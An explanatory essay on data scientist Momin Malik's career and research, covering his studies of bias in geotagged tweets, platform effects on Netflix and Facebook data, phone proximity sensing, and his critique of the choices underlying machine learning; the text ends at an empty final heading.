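# Momin Malik: his career from history of science to data science, and his critique of machine learning

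## Malik's education and career, and what he took from the history of science

Momin M. Malik is a data scientist at the Mayo Clinic, a hospital and research group in Rochester, Minnesota, where he studies how AI can be less effective in practice than researchers expected and how they could catch the problem earlier. He works on machine learning, in which computers find patterns in past data and use them to guess about new cases. He has written mostly about how these guesses go wrong when the data describe people.

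Malik took a degree in the history of science before he trained in computer science. Students of the history of science examine how scientists work and why a field accepts some results and not others, so he had learned to ask where a field's standards come from before he adopted them. He can also do the mathematics. This combination is unusual because many critics of machine learning have never practised it, and many practitioners never read the critics.

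### From Harvard to the Mayo Clinic

Malik received his bachelor's degree in history and science from Harvard in 2009. While he was a student, a professor told him about the university's Berkman Center for Internet & Society, now the Berkman Klein Center. The professor thought that disciplines would still train researchers but have less influence on what they studied, and that people from several fields should gather around a shared problem. The professor thought the center already worked this way, Malik recalled in a 2018 interview with two of its interns, Grayson and Quin, in *Get to Know Berkman Klein Fellow Momin Malik*.

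He joined the center's Youth and Media team and co-wrote *Youth and Digital Media: From Credibility to Information Quality*, published in February 2012, with Urs Gasser, the center's executive director; Sandra Cortesi, a fellow; and Ashley Lee, like Malik a research assistant. The report drew on more than three years of the team's research, according to Harvard Law School's *Berkman Center releases report on youth and digital media*. It reviewed studies, mostly from library science, sociology and education, of how people aged 18 and under search for information online, judge it and create their own.

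The Berkman Center's announcement, *Youth and Digital Media*, lists four findings. Search affects the quality of the information young people encounter. They judge that quality by cues and rules of thumb, especially visual and interactive ones. Making and sharing content builds skills that can help them search for and judge information, and skills from personal and social life can help with schoolwork. A review of selected literature can identify patterns like these but cannot show how common each one is.

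Malik finished a master's in Social Science of the Internet at the Oxford Internet Institute in 2012. He then moved to the School of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon University, where he earned two more master's degrees, one in machine learning and one in Computation, Organizations and Society. He completed his PhD in Societal Computing there in 2018. His dissertation, like his work with the computational social scientist Jürgen Pfeffer, dealt with what social media and phone data measure. That year he returned to Berkman Klein as a data science fellow. He then became director of data science at Avant-garde Health, a healthcare data startup in Boston, before moving to Mayo.

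Sources disagree about his titles. The University of Pennsylvania's profile *Momin Malik* lists him as Senior Data Science Analyst for AI ethics at Mayo's Center for Digital Health, while Mayo's page lists him as an Associate Consultant in pediatric research and Assistant Professor of Biomedical Informatics. Mayo's page is the better guide to his present job, and the analyst post is probably an earlier one. He was still at Mayo in spring 2026, since the American Statistical Association's programme entry *Momin Malik* lists Mayo as his affiliation for an April 29 presentation on evaluating machine learning classifiers with methods from diagnostic testing.

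At Pennsylvania, he is a part-time lecturer who has taught linear modeling and critical data studies. He also belongs to the Institute in Critical Quantitative, Computational, and Mixed Methodologies (ICQCM) at Johns Hopkins University. Sources differ on his role there. ICQCM's *Momin M. Malik, PhD* lists him as Senior Investigator, ICQCM's *Momin M. Malik* lists him as Director, and the Pennsylvania profile lists him as a fellow.

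### Contingency, and explaining things to outsiders

Malik told Grayson and Quin that the history of science is about how science actually works, rather than how textbooks present it. He came away with the sense that scientific knowledge could have turned out differently at many points, and that accident or politics helped decide the outcome.

Agre (1997) recounts in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* that researchers after the Second World War had several candidate technologies for describing thought in mechanical terms, including simulated neural networks, information theory, and cybernetic feedback. Only a handful of approaches defined AI's first decades, chiefly mathematical logic, search through possible solutions, and symbolic programming. Neural networks are now the basis of the leading AI systems. A student in 1975 who took AI to be the study of logic and search would have mistaken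 the field's methods at the time for something essential to it.

Malik said he also gained the habit of asking, as he learned technical material, how he would explain it to someone outside the field. He had come in as an outsider himself and wanted to help people who found the subject intimidating understand it too.

In the same interview, Malik said that data science in practice is essentially applied machine learning, and that it is popular because a set of very standardized tools can accomplish a lot. At the time, he was helping with a project to sort a nonprofit's grants into categories.

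A job like that usually calls for supervised learning, which means fitting a model to examples whose answers (labels) are known, so that it can guess the labels of new examples. Suppose that people have read *n* grant descriptions and given each a category. Write *x* for a description, turned into numbers such as word counts, and *y* for its category. The computer searches among many possible formulas *f* for one that makes the average error on the known examples small:

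(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ))

Here *L* is a penalty for a wrong guess. The chosen formula then assigns categories to grants that nobody has read. The procedure doesn't test whether the categories were sensible. They come from outside it, with whatever history they have, so a model can reproduce a bad scheme very accurately.

Malik's phrase is too narrow a definition of data science even for his own work. In the same conversation, he listed network analysis and statistical models among the techniques he was bringing to the center, and neither has to involve prediction. The phrase better describes what employers were paying for in 2018.

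### Critical technical practice

In 2018 Malik singled out Philip Agre's chapter as an inspiration. Agre took his PhD at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. The chapter is partly a memoir. As a student he was convinced that AI was stuck, and it took him years to work out why. He had absorbed the field's central habit, technical formalization, which means restating ideas precisely enough to build a mechanism from them, and he read every book he opened from other disciplines as a description of machinery. He broke this habit only when he stopped translating and learned the other vocabularies on their own terms. Military-linked research money paid his stipend during many of the months when he was reading phenomenology and literary theory.

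Agre's argument starts from the fact that computers represent things. The designer of a hospital record system first models what happens in a hospital, and the finished system brings that model into the hospital's daily work, so a mistaken model is a design fault. But AI, like other technical fields, had no regular way of examining its own assumptions, and its members tended to answer outside critics by saying that the critics had failed to understand some basic point. Agre wanted practitioners with a "split identity" (quoted in Northeastern University Library's *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*), who would work at both the craft of design and the critique of it. He called this a critical technical practice.

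Agre concedes that early AI programs were far more sophisticated than any earlier mechanical account of the mind, and that the field's real commitment was to a method in which the failure of one mechanism guides the design of the next. He argues that the field still needed philosophy because its ways of talking made alternatives hard even to conceive, so trial and error was limited to options it could already describe. His evidence is largely his own life and his reading of the field's history. He knew that few comparable memoirs existed, and he asked readers to take his as advice to be humble.

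Malik tried the idea out on a group at a conference in Munich in June 2019. In their *ICWSM Workshop on Critical Data Science*, Malik, Mayer and colleagues (2019) took participants through passages from Agre, then asked who counts as an insider for bringing about change, who should collaborate with whom, and what actions they could take. The slides include Agre's warning that a description may seem neutral to a sociologist but insulting to the people it describes. Claudia Müller-Birn, one of the organizers, has since worked with Hirsbrunner and Tebbe to adapt the approach to present-day data science by treating friction between disciplines as something a project can use.

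On March 2, 2020, Malik gave a talk at Harvard titled "Critical Technical Practice Revisited". The Harvard Kennedy School notice described him as a researcher who applies statistical modeling to critical questions about digital trace data, the records that people leave by using technology. He had just set out his own relation to Agre in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (Malik, 2020), where he wrote that he was intervening in the field as an actor rather than standing back as an analyst. He added that "critical technical theory" might be a better name for his approach, because the paper had no demonstrated application. The reservation is fair, since Agre had spent years building programs.

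In December 2021, Momin Malik and Maya Malik, of McGill University's School of Social Work, published a fuller treatment, *Critical Technical Awakenings*, in *Technology Ethics in Action*, a special issue that grew out of a Berkman Klein working group. They collect accounts by computer scientists who, like Agre, "woke up" from a narrow technical view of the world, and ask what such people have in common.

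Malik and Malik begin their explanation with research paradigms, the assumptions about reality, knowledge and value that researchers bring to their work. A positivist takes reality to be independent of the observer and knowable through neutral, preferably quantitative, observation. A constructivist holds that people build their realities through social processes and that there is no neutral standpoint for judging between them. Malik and Malik write that people in technical fields are often positivists without knowing it, and that waking up means noticing these assumptions and then rejecting them. They compare the process to critical consciousness, the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire's term for coming to see the social forces behind one's situation and acting on them. They argue that an awakening should end in an ethics of care, which their examples do not seem to have reached.

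The argument is weakest where it moves from noticing positivist assumptions to rejecting them. According to the paper, evidence cannot refute assumptions of this kind. If so, a positivist who has noticed hers may reasonably keep them. The paper quotes the physicists Jean Bricmont and Alan Sokal as a pure expression of positivism's appeal. They say that realism is a precondition for making intelligible claims at all, since someone who says that a virus causes a disease means that it really does. Malik's statistical work seems to need a similar assumption, because showing that a test overstates a model's accuracy requires supposing that the model has a true accuracy.

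The paper offers partial replies. It accepts that one person can hold assumptions from several paradigms at once. It also says that argument alone does not bring about awakenings, so it is written mainly for people already in the middle of one. That makes it more useful as a guide for the half-persuaded than as a case against positivism. All its examples are people who had an awakening, so it doesn't show how many others read the same critics and carried on as before.

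### Measuring an argument among scientists

In 2021 Malik also helped to apply quantitative methods to science itself, in a study of the reproducibility crisis, the worry that many published findings fail when other researchers repeat the work. Participants in the debate complained that it had no structure, with contaminated reagents, bad statistics and career incentives all under one label. Nelson, Ichikawa and colleagues (2021) examined whether the debate had a structure in *Mapping the discursive dimensions of the reproducibility crisis*.

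They gathered 464 English-language articles on biomedicine and psychology, choosing them for variety rather than at random, and kept the 353 that told a story about the crisis. Malik's three coauthors then read the articles and marked each passage by theme: the signs of a crisis, its sources, the solutions, and what was at stake. All three coded the same 53 articles to check how well they agreed, and the team kept only the 29 themes that scored at least 0.60 on kappa, a measure of agreement.

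The next step was correspondence analysis, a way of drawing a map from a table of counts or shares. Each article gets a profile, the share *p*ⱼ of its coded text that goes to each theme *j*, and the method compares this with the average profile *c*ⱼ:

*d*² = Σ (*p*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ)² / *c*ⱼ

Articles that resemble the average appear near the center of the map, and unusual ones appear far from it. If the articles had formed separate camps, the middle would have been fairly empty.

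Most articles clustered around three themes, transparency, incentives and publishing culture, which took up about 9%, 8% and 6% of the average profile. Three smaller groups stood apart. One focused on reagents, one on statistical methods, and one argued that nature is so variable that failed replications are unsurprising. Journalists and scientists wrote about much the same things, and the intended audience made more difference. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical structure, articles by journalists and scientists scored 0.71, while articles for scientific and popular venues scored 0.52.

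The main map captures only 16% of the variation among articles, so it is weak evidence that the debate is unified. But a separate clustering, which used about 75% of the variation, also put the largest group at the center. The team also redrew the sample 1,000 times to test how much the map depended on their choice of articles, and found that their deliberately varied sample had more spread than the redrawn ones. A common core is stronger evidence of a unified debate in a varied sample than in a uniform one.

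Their data don't fully support their conclusion that there is consensus on what reform should look like. The coding recorded whether an article discussed a topic such as transparency, but not whether its author was for or against it. The kappa threshold also favored concrete topics, because the coders agreed well on named people and events but much less on complex ideas, such as whether scientists should expect less reproducibility.

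The same four authors also wrote a companion paper that is closer to ordinary history of science, *Psychology Exceptionalism and the Multiple Discovery of the Replication Crisis* (Chung, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2021). They object that commentators keep tracing the crisis to psychology's own history, methods and subject matter, and seldom consider what psychology shares with other fields. The map gives them some support, since biomedical scientists and psychologists are both at its core.

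## What social media and phone data measure: the doctoral work and Jürgen Pfeffer

Social scientists often study things they cannot measure directly, such as friendship, health or public opinion. They call such a thing a construct, and the measurable quantity they use in its place a proxy. A researcher who wants to map friendships might count Facebook links. Even an exact count can be a poor measure of friendship, because people also link to relatives, colleagues and near-strangers, and some close friends never join Facebook.

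Digital trace data, such as posts, ratings, friend links and phone sensor readings, give researchers large numbers of inexpensive proxies for what they want to study. People leave these records for their own reasons, so a researcher has no control over who takes part or what the system prompts them to do. In his 2018 thesis, *Bias and beyond in digital trace data*, Malik argued that such data, however large and rich, are biased in who appears in them, which actions they contain and what behavior they capture.

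Malik did much of this work with Jürgen Pfeffer, and they wrote papers together on geotagged tweets, platform design and phone sensors. Pfeffer studied computer science in Vienna and worked for ten years in consulting and research institutes before his doctorate. He was an assistant research professor of societal computing, the field of Malik's PhD, at Carnegie Mellon until he moved to Munich in 2016, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Chair of Computational Social Science*. TU Wien DIGHUM's *Jürgen Pfeffer* also lists him as an adjunct professor in Malik's old department, the Institute for Software Research.

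### Who sends geotagged tweets

Twitter users could choose to attach their exact coordinates to their tweets. Researchers used these geotags to study travel, disasters, disease and dialect, partly because the data were plentiful and a map of them looked much like a map of the US population. In *Population Bias in Geotagged Tweets* (2015), Malik, Lamba and colleagues tested whether the people who geotagged were spread across the country in the same way as the population.

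They collected about 145 million geotagged tweets that 2.6 million accounts sent from the contiguous United States between April 1 and July 1, 2013. They assigned each account to the block group it tweeted from most. Block groups are the smallest areas for which the Census Bureau publishes data. Then they compared the number of users in each of 215,795 block groups with its population in the 2010 census.

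If every resident were equally likely to geotag, the number of users *U* would be a fixed share α of the population *P*, give or take some noise. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with a slope β of 1:

log *U* = log α + β log *P* + noise

They checked the test by running it on the number of men, who make up about half the population almost everywhere. The slope was within 0.002 of 1, and population accounted for 97.5% of the variation. For geotag users, the slope was 0.49, and population accounted for 11% of the variation. At that slope, a block group with twice as many people has only about 40% more geotag users.

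Neighboring block groups resemble each other, so 215,795 of them carry less information than the same number of unrelated places would. An ordinary regression ignores this and makes its estimates look too certain. The team therefore used a spatial errors model, which lets the error *u* in each place depend on the errors next door:

log *U* = *X*β + *u*, where *u* = λ*Wu* + ε

Here *X* holds the census figures, *W* records which block groups share a border, λ measures how strongly neighbors' errors move together, and ε is ordinary noise. Once they had fitted the model, they found no significant correlation between neighbors in the errors that remained. For accounts with at least five tweets, Malik and colleagues estimated these associations, each with the other factors held constant:

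| 1% more residents who are | Predicted change in geotag users |
|---|---|
| aged 18–29 | +0.39% |
| Asian | +0.11% |
| aged 65 or over | +0.10% |
| Black | +0.04% |
| Hispanic or Latino | +0.02% |
| rural | −0.06% |
| aged 10–17 | −0.10% |
| aged 50–64 | −0.18% |

The paper's text overstates these effects a hundredfold, giving 39% for young adults, because of a misreading of the coefficients. Places with higher incomes also had more geotag users, as did places farther east or near either coast. The abstract reports that population has no effect after controlling for other factors. The model already includes the number of residents in five age bands that together cover everyone over nine, so total population has little left to explain.

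These results describe places, so the higher number of geotag users in block groups with more residents over 65 doesn't show that the older residents sent the tweets. Visitors also complicate the results, because the census doesn't count foreign tourists, about 70 million of whom came to the United States in 2013. The Las Vegas Strip and Los Angeles airport attracted more geotaggers than anywhere else. The study is strong evidence that geotaggers are not a random sample of the population, but weaker evidence about which residents they are.

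It also left open whether geotaggers resemble other Twitter users. Huang and Carley (2019) studied that question at Carnegie Mellon in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter*, using more than 40 billion tweets from 20 million users. They found that geotagging differs between groups of users, so even a conclusion about Twitter alone can be wrong if it is based on geotagged tweets.

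### How a platform's design changes behavior

A representative set of users would not solve the whole problem, because platforms are designed to influence what their users do. A platform effect is a change in users' recorded behavior caused by the platform's design. Companies can measure one by showing a new feature to a random half of their users, but outsiders rarely see the results. Pfeffer and Derek Ruths had raised the issue in *Science* in 2014, but without data to show how large such effects were. Two years later, Malik and Pfeffer's *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data* estimated two of them from outside the companies.

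They used regression discontinuity, a method that looks for a jump at a cutoff. Suppose that a site changes on date *c* and nothing else does. Behavior just before *c* then shows what people would have done just after it if the site had stayed the same. The analyst fits one curve to the days before and another to the days after, and measures the gap where they meet:

effect = (average just after *c*) − (average just before *c*)

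The first data set was a large collection of dated film ratings, from 1 to 5, that Netflix had released for a prediction contest. Yehuda Koren, a member of the winning team, had noticed that the average rating jumped in early 2004. He ruled out an influx of new users who gave higher ratings, since existing users' ratings also rose after the jump. He guessed that Netflix had reworded the labels on its scale, perhaps from "superb movie" to "loved it". Malik and Pfeffer dated the jump to about March 12, 2004 and put it at roughly 0.12 points, or 3% of the range. They found no public record of a change, and Netflix did not answer their inquiry. A design change is still the most likely explanation, since millions of people rarely start giving higher ratings all at once, but it is unconfirmed.

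The documented cause in the Facebook case is "People You May Know", a feature the company introduced on March 26, 2008 to suggest new links, largely among friends of friends. Users in Facebook's New Orleans network had been adding about 314 links a day. Malik and Pfeffer estimated that the feature added another 201 to 319 a day, depending on how heavily they smoothed the daily counts. They wrote that the rate nearly doubled, which fits their higher estimates, but the lowest is a rise of 64%.

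The new links also completed more triangles. A link completes a triangle when the two people it joins share a friend, so a link between two people with six friends in common completes six. The average link completed about 6.0 triangles before the launch, and that figure then rose by 3.85, or a little over 63%. A researcher who took Facebook links for friendships would have concluded that people in New Orleans suddenly began making more friends in the last week of March, and that they had more friends in common with the new ones.

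It is harder to say which period gives the truer picture of friendship. An earlier study of the same data, by Zignani and colleagues, found that 60% of the extra links joined people who could have linked more than six months earlier. Some users may have been recording friendships they already had, in which case the feature made Facebook a better proxy for friendship. Malik and Pfeffer's estimate cannot settle this, because it measures only how much the design affects the number of links.

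Attributing a jump to the design assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued. A news event, a second new feature or a change in how the researchers collected the data could produce the same pattern. As a check, Malik and Pfeffer tested each of the other days as if it were the day of the change. In the Netflix data, they found false jumps only within two days of the real one. But they had also used this check to choose how much smoothing to apply, rejecting the amount that cross-validation favored because it produced jumps throughout the series. Their margins of error are probably too narrow as well, because the method treats each day as unrelated to the day before.

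These weaknesses matter less for Facebook than for Netflix, because the Facebook launch date is known and the jump is large. The Facebook data included only about half of the network's users, and 41% of the rows had no date. These gaps make the daily counts rough, but they are unlikely to have created a jump on launch day.

### Proximity, interaction and friendship

Phones can log where their owners are and which other devices are nearby, and some researchers have treated these readings as measurements of social interaction. Malik told Grayson and Quin that the sensors measure proximity, not interaction. Proximity data can link strangers who sit side by side on a train every morning and miss old friends who live in different cities and don't meet all year. The sociologist jimi adams had made a similar objection in 2010 to a study that inferred friendships from phone data.

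In *Can Smartphone Co-locations Detect Friendship?* (2020), Malik, Doryab and colleagues measured proximity and friendship separately and then compared them. They put a logging app on the phones of members of a US college fraternity and asked them three times over nine weeks who their friends were. The final analysis covered 48 men. The team used location and WiFi records to calculate 2,513 features of the time each pair spent together or apart, such as their average distance at night. They fitted a supervised learning model to predict from these features whether one man had named the other as a friend.

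The model was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 77.4% for always guessing "not friends". The model found only 21% of the friendships, though 69% of the pairs it labeled as friends were friends. When the team fitted it to the first four weeks of data and tested it on the last four, excluding spring break, it found 11% of the friendships. It failed to detect when friendships began or ended.

The abstract describes the main result as 30% above a random baseline. This means a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.30, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect classification. The location data therefore contain some information about friendship, but not enough to rely on for any given pair. On average over the whole study, mutual friends were clearly closer together than other pairs, but Malik and colleagues found that distances varied too much from week to week for this pattern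 to be useful for classification.

Better sensors might have given better results. The app used a low-power location setting to save battery, and the Bluetooth data were useless because Apple and Google had stopped giving apps a fixed identifier for each nearby device. *The Strength of Friendship Ties in Proximity Sensor Data* (2014) describes earlier findings that Bluetooth, with a range of about ten meters, reflects social interaction closely in many cases, and notes that radio badges with a range of one to four meters pick up only face-to-face contact. *Offline Behaviors of Online Friends* (2018) reports that people who interact more on Facebook, or by calls and texts, also spend more time physically near each other. Proximity data from a good enough badge therefore come close to measuring interaction, but they are a weaker measure of friendship, since people also spend hours face to face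 with colleagues they dislike.

### When a biased source is good enough

Whether a bias matters depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Tracing an infection requires knowing who was near whom, and a phone may record this better than a questionnaire because people are bad at recalling whom they have met. But a researcher studying loneliness has to ask people whom they consider friends. Averages can also be good enough when individual guesses are not, as in the fraternity.

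Bias in who appears is the easiest kind to correct, at least on paper. If a source has too many young adults, one can average the results within each group *g* and weight each group by its share of the population:

corrected average = Σ (*N*ᵍ/*N*) *ȳ*ᵍ

Here *N*ᵍ is the number of people in group *g*, *N* is the size of the whole population, and *ȳ*ᵍ is the average among the group's members who appear in the data. The correction works only if those members resemble the rest of their group. A 25-year-old who broadcasts her location may differ from one who doesn't, and the census doesn't record that difference. Weights that work in one region may also fail in another. Jiang, Li and Ye argue in *Understanding demographic and socioeconomic biases of geotagged Twitter users* that the biases vary between regions in ways a single national model cannot capture.

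Malik and colleagues advised researchers to limit their conclusions to geotag users. They also suggested using the bias as a signal. If geotaggers tend to live in certain kinds of neighborhood, a change in their numbers might be an early sign of gentrification or decline. Platform effects make this risky. Malik and Pfeffer found that geotagged tweets in the United States fell suddenly on September 18, 2014, the day Twitter updated profiles in its iPhone app. A researcher studying one city who didn't know about the update could easily have attributed the drop to a change in the city. Weighting would not have helped, because the drop was in everyone's data at once.

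In his thesis, Malik proposed studying data in the setting they came from instead of generalizing statistically from large samples. In one of his two examples, he worked with public health researchers who used Twitter to reach people rather than to measure them. The other combined phone sensors with surveys, as the fraternity study did. *Combining sensors and surveys to study social contexts* (2022), which cites the thesis, applies the same combination to scientific conferences. Samples studied this way can still be unrepresentative. The fraternity researchers knew exactly who belonged to the fraternity and who had dropped out of the study, but 48 men at one university are no more representative of the country than 2.6 million geotaggers.

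Malik took a less drastic position with demographers at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research in April 2022. In *A Critical Perspective on Measurement in Digital Trace Data and Machine Learning*, Malik (2022) argued that practically every traditional problem of measurement has an underappreciated modern counterpart. Established statistical frameworks can reduce some of these problems, others call for careful study design, and better wording is enough to fix those that arise only when researchers describe their results. This position allows more use of large data sets than the thesis did, and it is more useful to demographers, who can often check a digital source against a census.

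### New routes to the data

Researchers can now ask people to download their own records from a platform and share them, a method known as data donation. Researchers then don't have to get the data directly from the company, but *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) concludes that the method changes where several sources of error arise rather than removing them. Some people are more willing to share than others, and those who complete a donation may differ from those who do not. The files also differ between platforms and change over time, so a change in a platform's design can still look like a change in its users' behavior.

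Medical devices have the same problem. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) warns that a firmware update or a retrained algorithm can weaken conclusions based on an earlier validation study. It recommends repeating the validation after important changes and keeping version histories. Malik and Pfeffer had to guess about Netflix because they had no such history.

European law now lets some outsiders request information of this kind. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can approve "vetted researchers", who may obtain data that the largest platforms and search engines do not ordinarily release, according to *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. In July 2025, the European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) announced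 the detailed rules, which cover data formats and documentation. The rules took effect on October 29 that year and extend to data on how recommendation systems work, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025).

This is far more than Malik and Pfeffer had in 2016, when they depended on a crawl of public profiles and data left over from a contest. But the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, so a study of how friendships form might not qualify. Regulators had received only 49 applications by May 19, 2026, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission (2026).

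## The four choices behind machine learning: Malik's 2020 paper

New access rules can improve researchers' data, but researchers still have to decide how to analyze it. In *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, a draft he completed at Berkman Klein in February 2020, Malik set aside most problems with data and asked what people give up when they decide to use machine learning at all.

He limits the argument to people who use machine learning without any other method, apply it to social questions and mean well, so he can't put their failures down to bad intentions. In his account, such people have made four choices, often without noticing:

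| Choice | What it costs, according to Malik |
|---|---|
| Quantitative over qualitative analysis | Researchers measure proxies instead of constructs and lose sight of what events mean to people |
| Probability models over other models, such as simulations | People become fixed entities with properties, and a group's typical value stands in for each member |
| Prediction over explanation | Models are a poor guide to causes and can fail when circumstances change or people react |
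| Cross-validation (fitting a model to part of the data and testing it on the rest) over other tests | Estimates of how well a model will do on new data can be too favorable |

A fault at one level affects every level below it. A model trained on carelessly labeled posts can pass even a well-designed test, but the result doesn't show what the posts mean.

How much the upper levels matter depends on the purpose. Malik points out that creditworthiness is a construct, while a bank can observe whether a loan is repaid. A bank that only wants to know who will repay can check its predictions against actual repayments, without defining creditworthiness. The ordering matters most when people treat a result as evidence about something nobody measured.

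### What a measurement leaves out

Malik borrows an example from Michael Quinn Patton, who writes on qualitative methods. When Patton's granddaughter was born, the hospital recorded her weight and her Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition, but not why her parents chose her name or what her birth meant to them. Such records are the right source for studying trends across many births, but not for questions about meaning, because later analysis can't recover information that was never recorded.

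The gap between a measurement and its target can also do practical harm. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported that a major healthcare company's algorithm gave Black patients lower priority for care than equally sick patients who were not Black. Illness is hard to measure, so the model predicted healthcare costs instead. The health system spends less on Black patients, so they looked healthier than they were. Even perfect predictions of cost would not have prevented this mistake.

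This case supports the ordering, but it gives less support to Malik's preferred remedy of building qualitative research into any rigorous project. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing equally sick patients, which they could do only because they had another numerical measure of sickness. A developer could also train the model on that better measure.

Malik also worries that numbers can override people's own accounts. A 1975 analysis of graduate admissions at Berkeley found no evidence of bias in favor of men once it adjusted for the departments people had applied to. He notes that this conclusion assumed men and women were equally qualified, and he suggests examining the experience of women in the graduate programs. But Berkeley had admitted those women, so their experiences could show how the programs treated them, not whether the university had rejected other women because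 of their sex.

### Group averages and individual people

Probability models usually start from a table with a row for each person and a column for each property. The sociologist Andrew Abbott objected in 1988 that this layout contradicts major theories in his field, in which the meaning of an event depends on its place in a person's life or in a sequence of events. Race is a good example. Malik adopts Issa Kohler-Hausmann's argument that race shapes so many of the other entries in a row that changing the race entry alone produces a meaningless comparison.

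The model then summarizes the table with central tendencies, meaning typical values such as a mean, a median or the most common class. Suppose that a model must make the same guess *c* for everyone in a group, and that the penalty for each person is the squared error. The average penalty is

(1/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *c*)²

If the model makes the same guess *c* for everyone, the slope of the mean squared error is −(2/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *c*), which is zero when *c* is the mean of the *y*ᵢ. If the penalty is the absolute error, the best guess is the median, and if it is the number of wrong classifications, the best guess is the most common class. With more columns, the model can make different guesses for people with different properties, but each is still an estimate of the typical value for people like them.

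Malik therefore regards "personalized" medicine and "individualized" risk scores as averages over smaller and smaller groups. Once a group contains only one person, the model can only restate that person's data.

Insurers relied on group averages long before computers. In the late nineteenth century, American life insurers charged Black customers more, and Julius Chappelle, a Black state representative in Massachusetts, proposed a ban. The lawyer who led the opposition cited census death rates from 1870, which were 17.28 for Black Americans and 14.74 for white Americans. Chappelle's allies replied that these figures did not describe the present or future of Black people in Massachusetts, and the bill passed. Malik, who takes the story from the historian Dan Bouk, adds a separate objection: the figures may well have been accurate, but charging by them still made inequality worse. Better statistics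 could resolve the allies' objection without resolving his.

Malik goes too far when he writes that using a central tendency "invariably punishes outliers". Group pricing is unfair to drivers who are safer than their group, but a reckless driver who lives among careful ones pays less for insurance than his own risk would justify. Designers can also plan for variation, as the US Air Force did when it switched to adjustable seats after finding that a seat built for the average pilot fitted no actual pilot.

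### Why a good prediction can be a poor explanation

Supervised learning looks for whatever correlates with the answer. A correlation between *x* and *y* can arise because *x* causes *y*, because *y* causes *x*, or because something else causes both, and the difference doesn't matter for prediction.

Malik draws on the statistician Galit Shmueli to argue that a false model can predict better than the true one. Suppose an outcome equals β times a single factor, which has mean 0 and variance 1, plus random noise with variance σ². Estimating β from *n* people adds about σ²/*n* to the average squared error on new cases, while ignoring the factor adds β². With σ² = 1 and *n* = 100, a model that ignores the factor predicts better when β is between −0.1 and 0.1. But someone who used that model to decide what to change would overlook a real cause. The problem shrinks as *n* grows, but it can be large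 enough to matter in practice.

Malik's best example comes from Leo Breiman, a statistician who championed prediction. In the late 1970s, Breiman studied delays in criminal cases and showed a group of Colorado judges a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of simple questions. One branch separated out District N, where cases took longer. As Breiman left, he heard one judge tell another that he had known District N was "dragging their feet". But the tree showed only that cases there took longer, and it could have looked the same if the district had been short of money or staff.

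The judge made this mistake with a model he could read, and Malik concludes that interpretable models can give people a false sense that they understand the world. He also sees an advantage in interpretability, because people who can read a model may notice that it conflicts with what they know, which gives its maker a chance to explain that it contains only correlations.

Malik's example of a correlation that stopped working is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from people's searches. Its developers tested it properly, on separate blocks of time. But flu coincided with winter in their data, so the model relied heavily on searches connected with winter, and it failed in use. David Lazer and colleagues called this overfitting, meaning that the model had learned accidental features of its data. Malik thinks the failure is more a lesson about causes. He accepts that more data would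 probably have improved the system, but warns that some other causal process might still have made it fail later.

Researchers who aim for an explanation may still not get a correct one. Malik describes how Kevin Arceneaux and colleagues tested a campaign to get people to vote, using a sample of over a million. They matched people on age, gender, party registration and past voting, but the method still gave the wrong answer because people who can be reached by phone differ from those who can't in ways these records didn't capture.

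### Models that change what they describe

Malik argues that these choices matter even when a model works in practice, because it may work by changing what it describes, an effect called performativity. For example, traders use the Black-Scholes model to price options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. As they use it, market prices move toward the model's prices, whether or not it described them before.

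He also cites his work with Pfeffer on platform effects. Suppose a model predicts which Facebook users will link to each other, and the site then suggests those people to one another. Some accept, so more of the model's predictions come true, even if those users would never have linked without the suggestion.

A modest version of performativity holds that people's reactions to a model's predictions explain part of its success. Researchers can test this by withholding the predictions in a random share of cases, and Malik recommends performativity mainly as a source of such hypotheses. The strongest version, that models work only by transforming the world, is hard to believe, since a weather forecast can be right without affecting the weather.

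### When prediction is enough

In 2015, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many policy decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, but not why, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Write *x* for the action, *y* for the outcome and π for the payoff:

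dπ/d*x* = ∂π/∂*x* + (∂π/∂*y*)(d*y*/d*x*)

In an umbrella problem, d*y*/d*x* is zero, so the last term disappears. The remaining term still depends on *y*, because an umbrella is useful only in the rain, and a forecast is enough to provide the value of *y*.

Malik accepts that such problems may exist but doubts several of the proposed examples. One was to use Yelp reviews to decide which restaurants to inspect. Restaurants could change how closely they follow the rules based on how inspectors choose their targets, so the action would affect the outcome. Another was to predict which teachers will add the most value, but this relies on test scores as a proxy for learning.

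His own candidate has a similar weakness. He proposes using patterns in patients' genes to decide who should have chemotherapy for breast cancer. Chemotherapy is meant to change what happens to the patient, so this isn't strictly an umbrella problem. He notes that it took an experiment to establish that doctors should use the genetic results as a second step after a clinical diagnosis. One would expect to need an experiment if the decision depends on what the treatment causes.

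Malik acknowledges that qualitative research has its own failures. Exposing what people privately think can be more invasive than surveillance, and ethnography has helped further oppression. Findings from a few cases are also hard to generalize.

He also partly concedes that the limits come from the field's culture. Many of them disappear if researchers add a randomized trial, a causal analysis or qualitative work, although combining these methods well requires either years of extra training or collaborators who may see the world very differently. Opinion polls and most social statistics also depend on both proxies and averages. The paper therefore works better as a checklist for planning a project than as a case against machine learning. Malik himself thinks machine learning with cross-validation is very likely the right approach for trying out a system that sorts cases into given categories.

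### Can an algorithm be biased?

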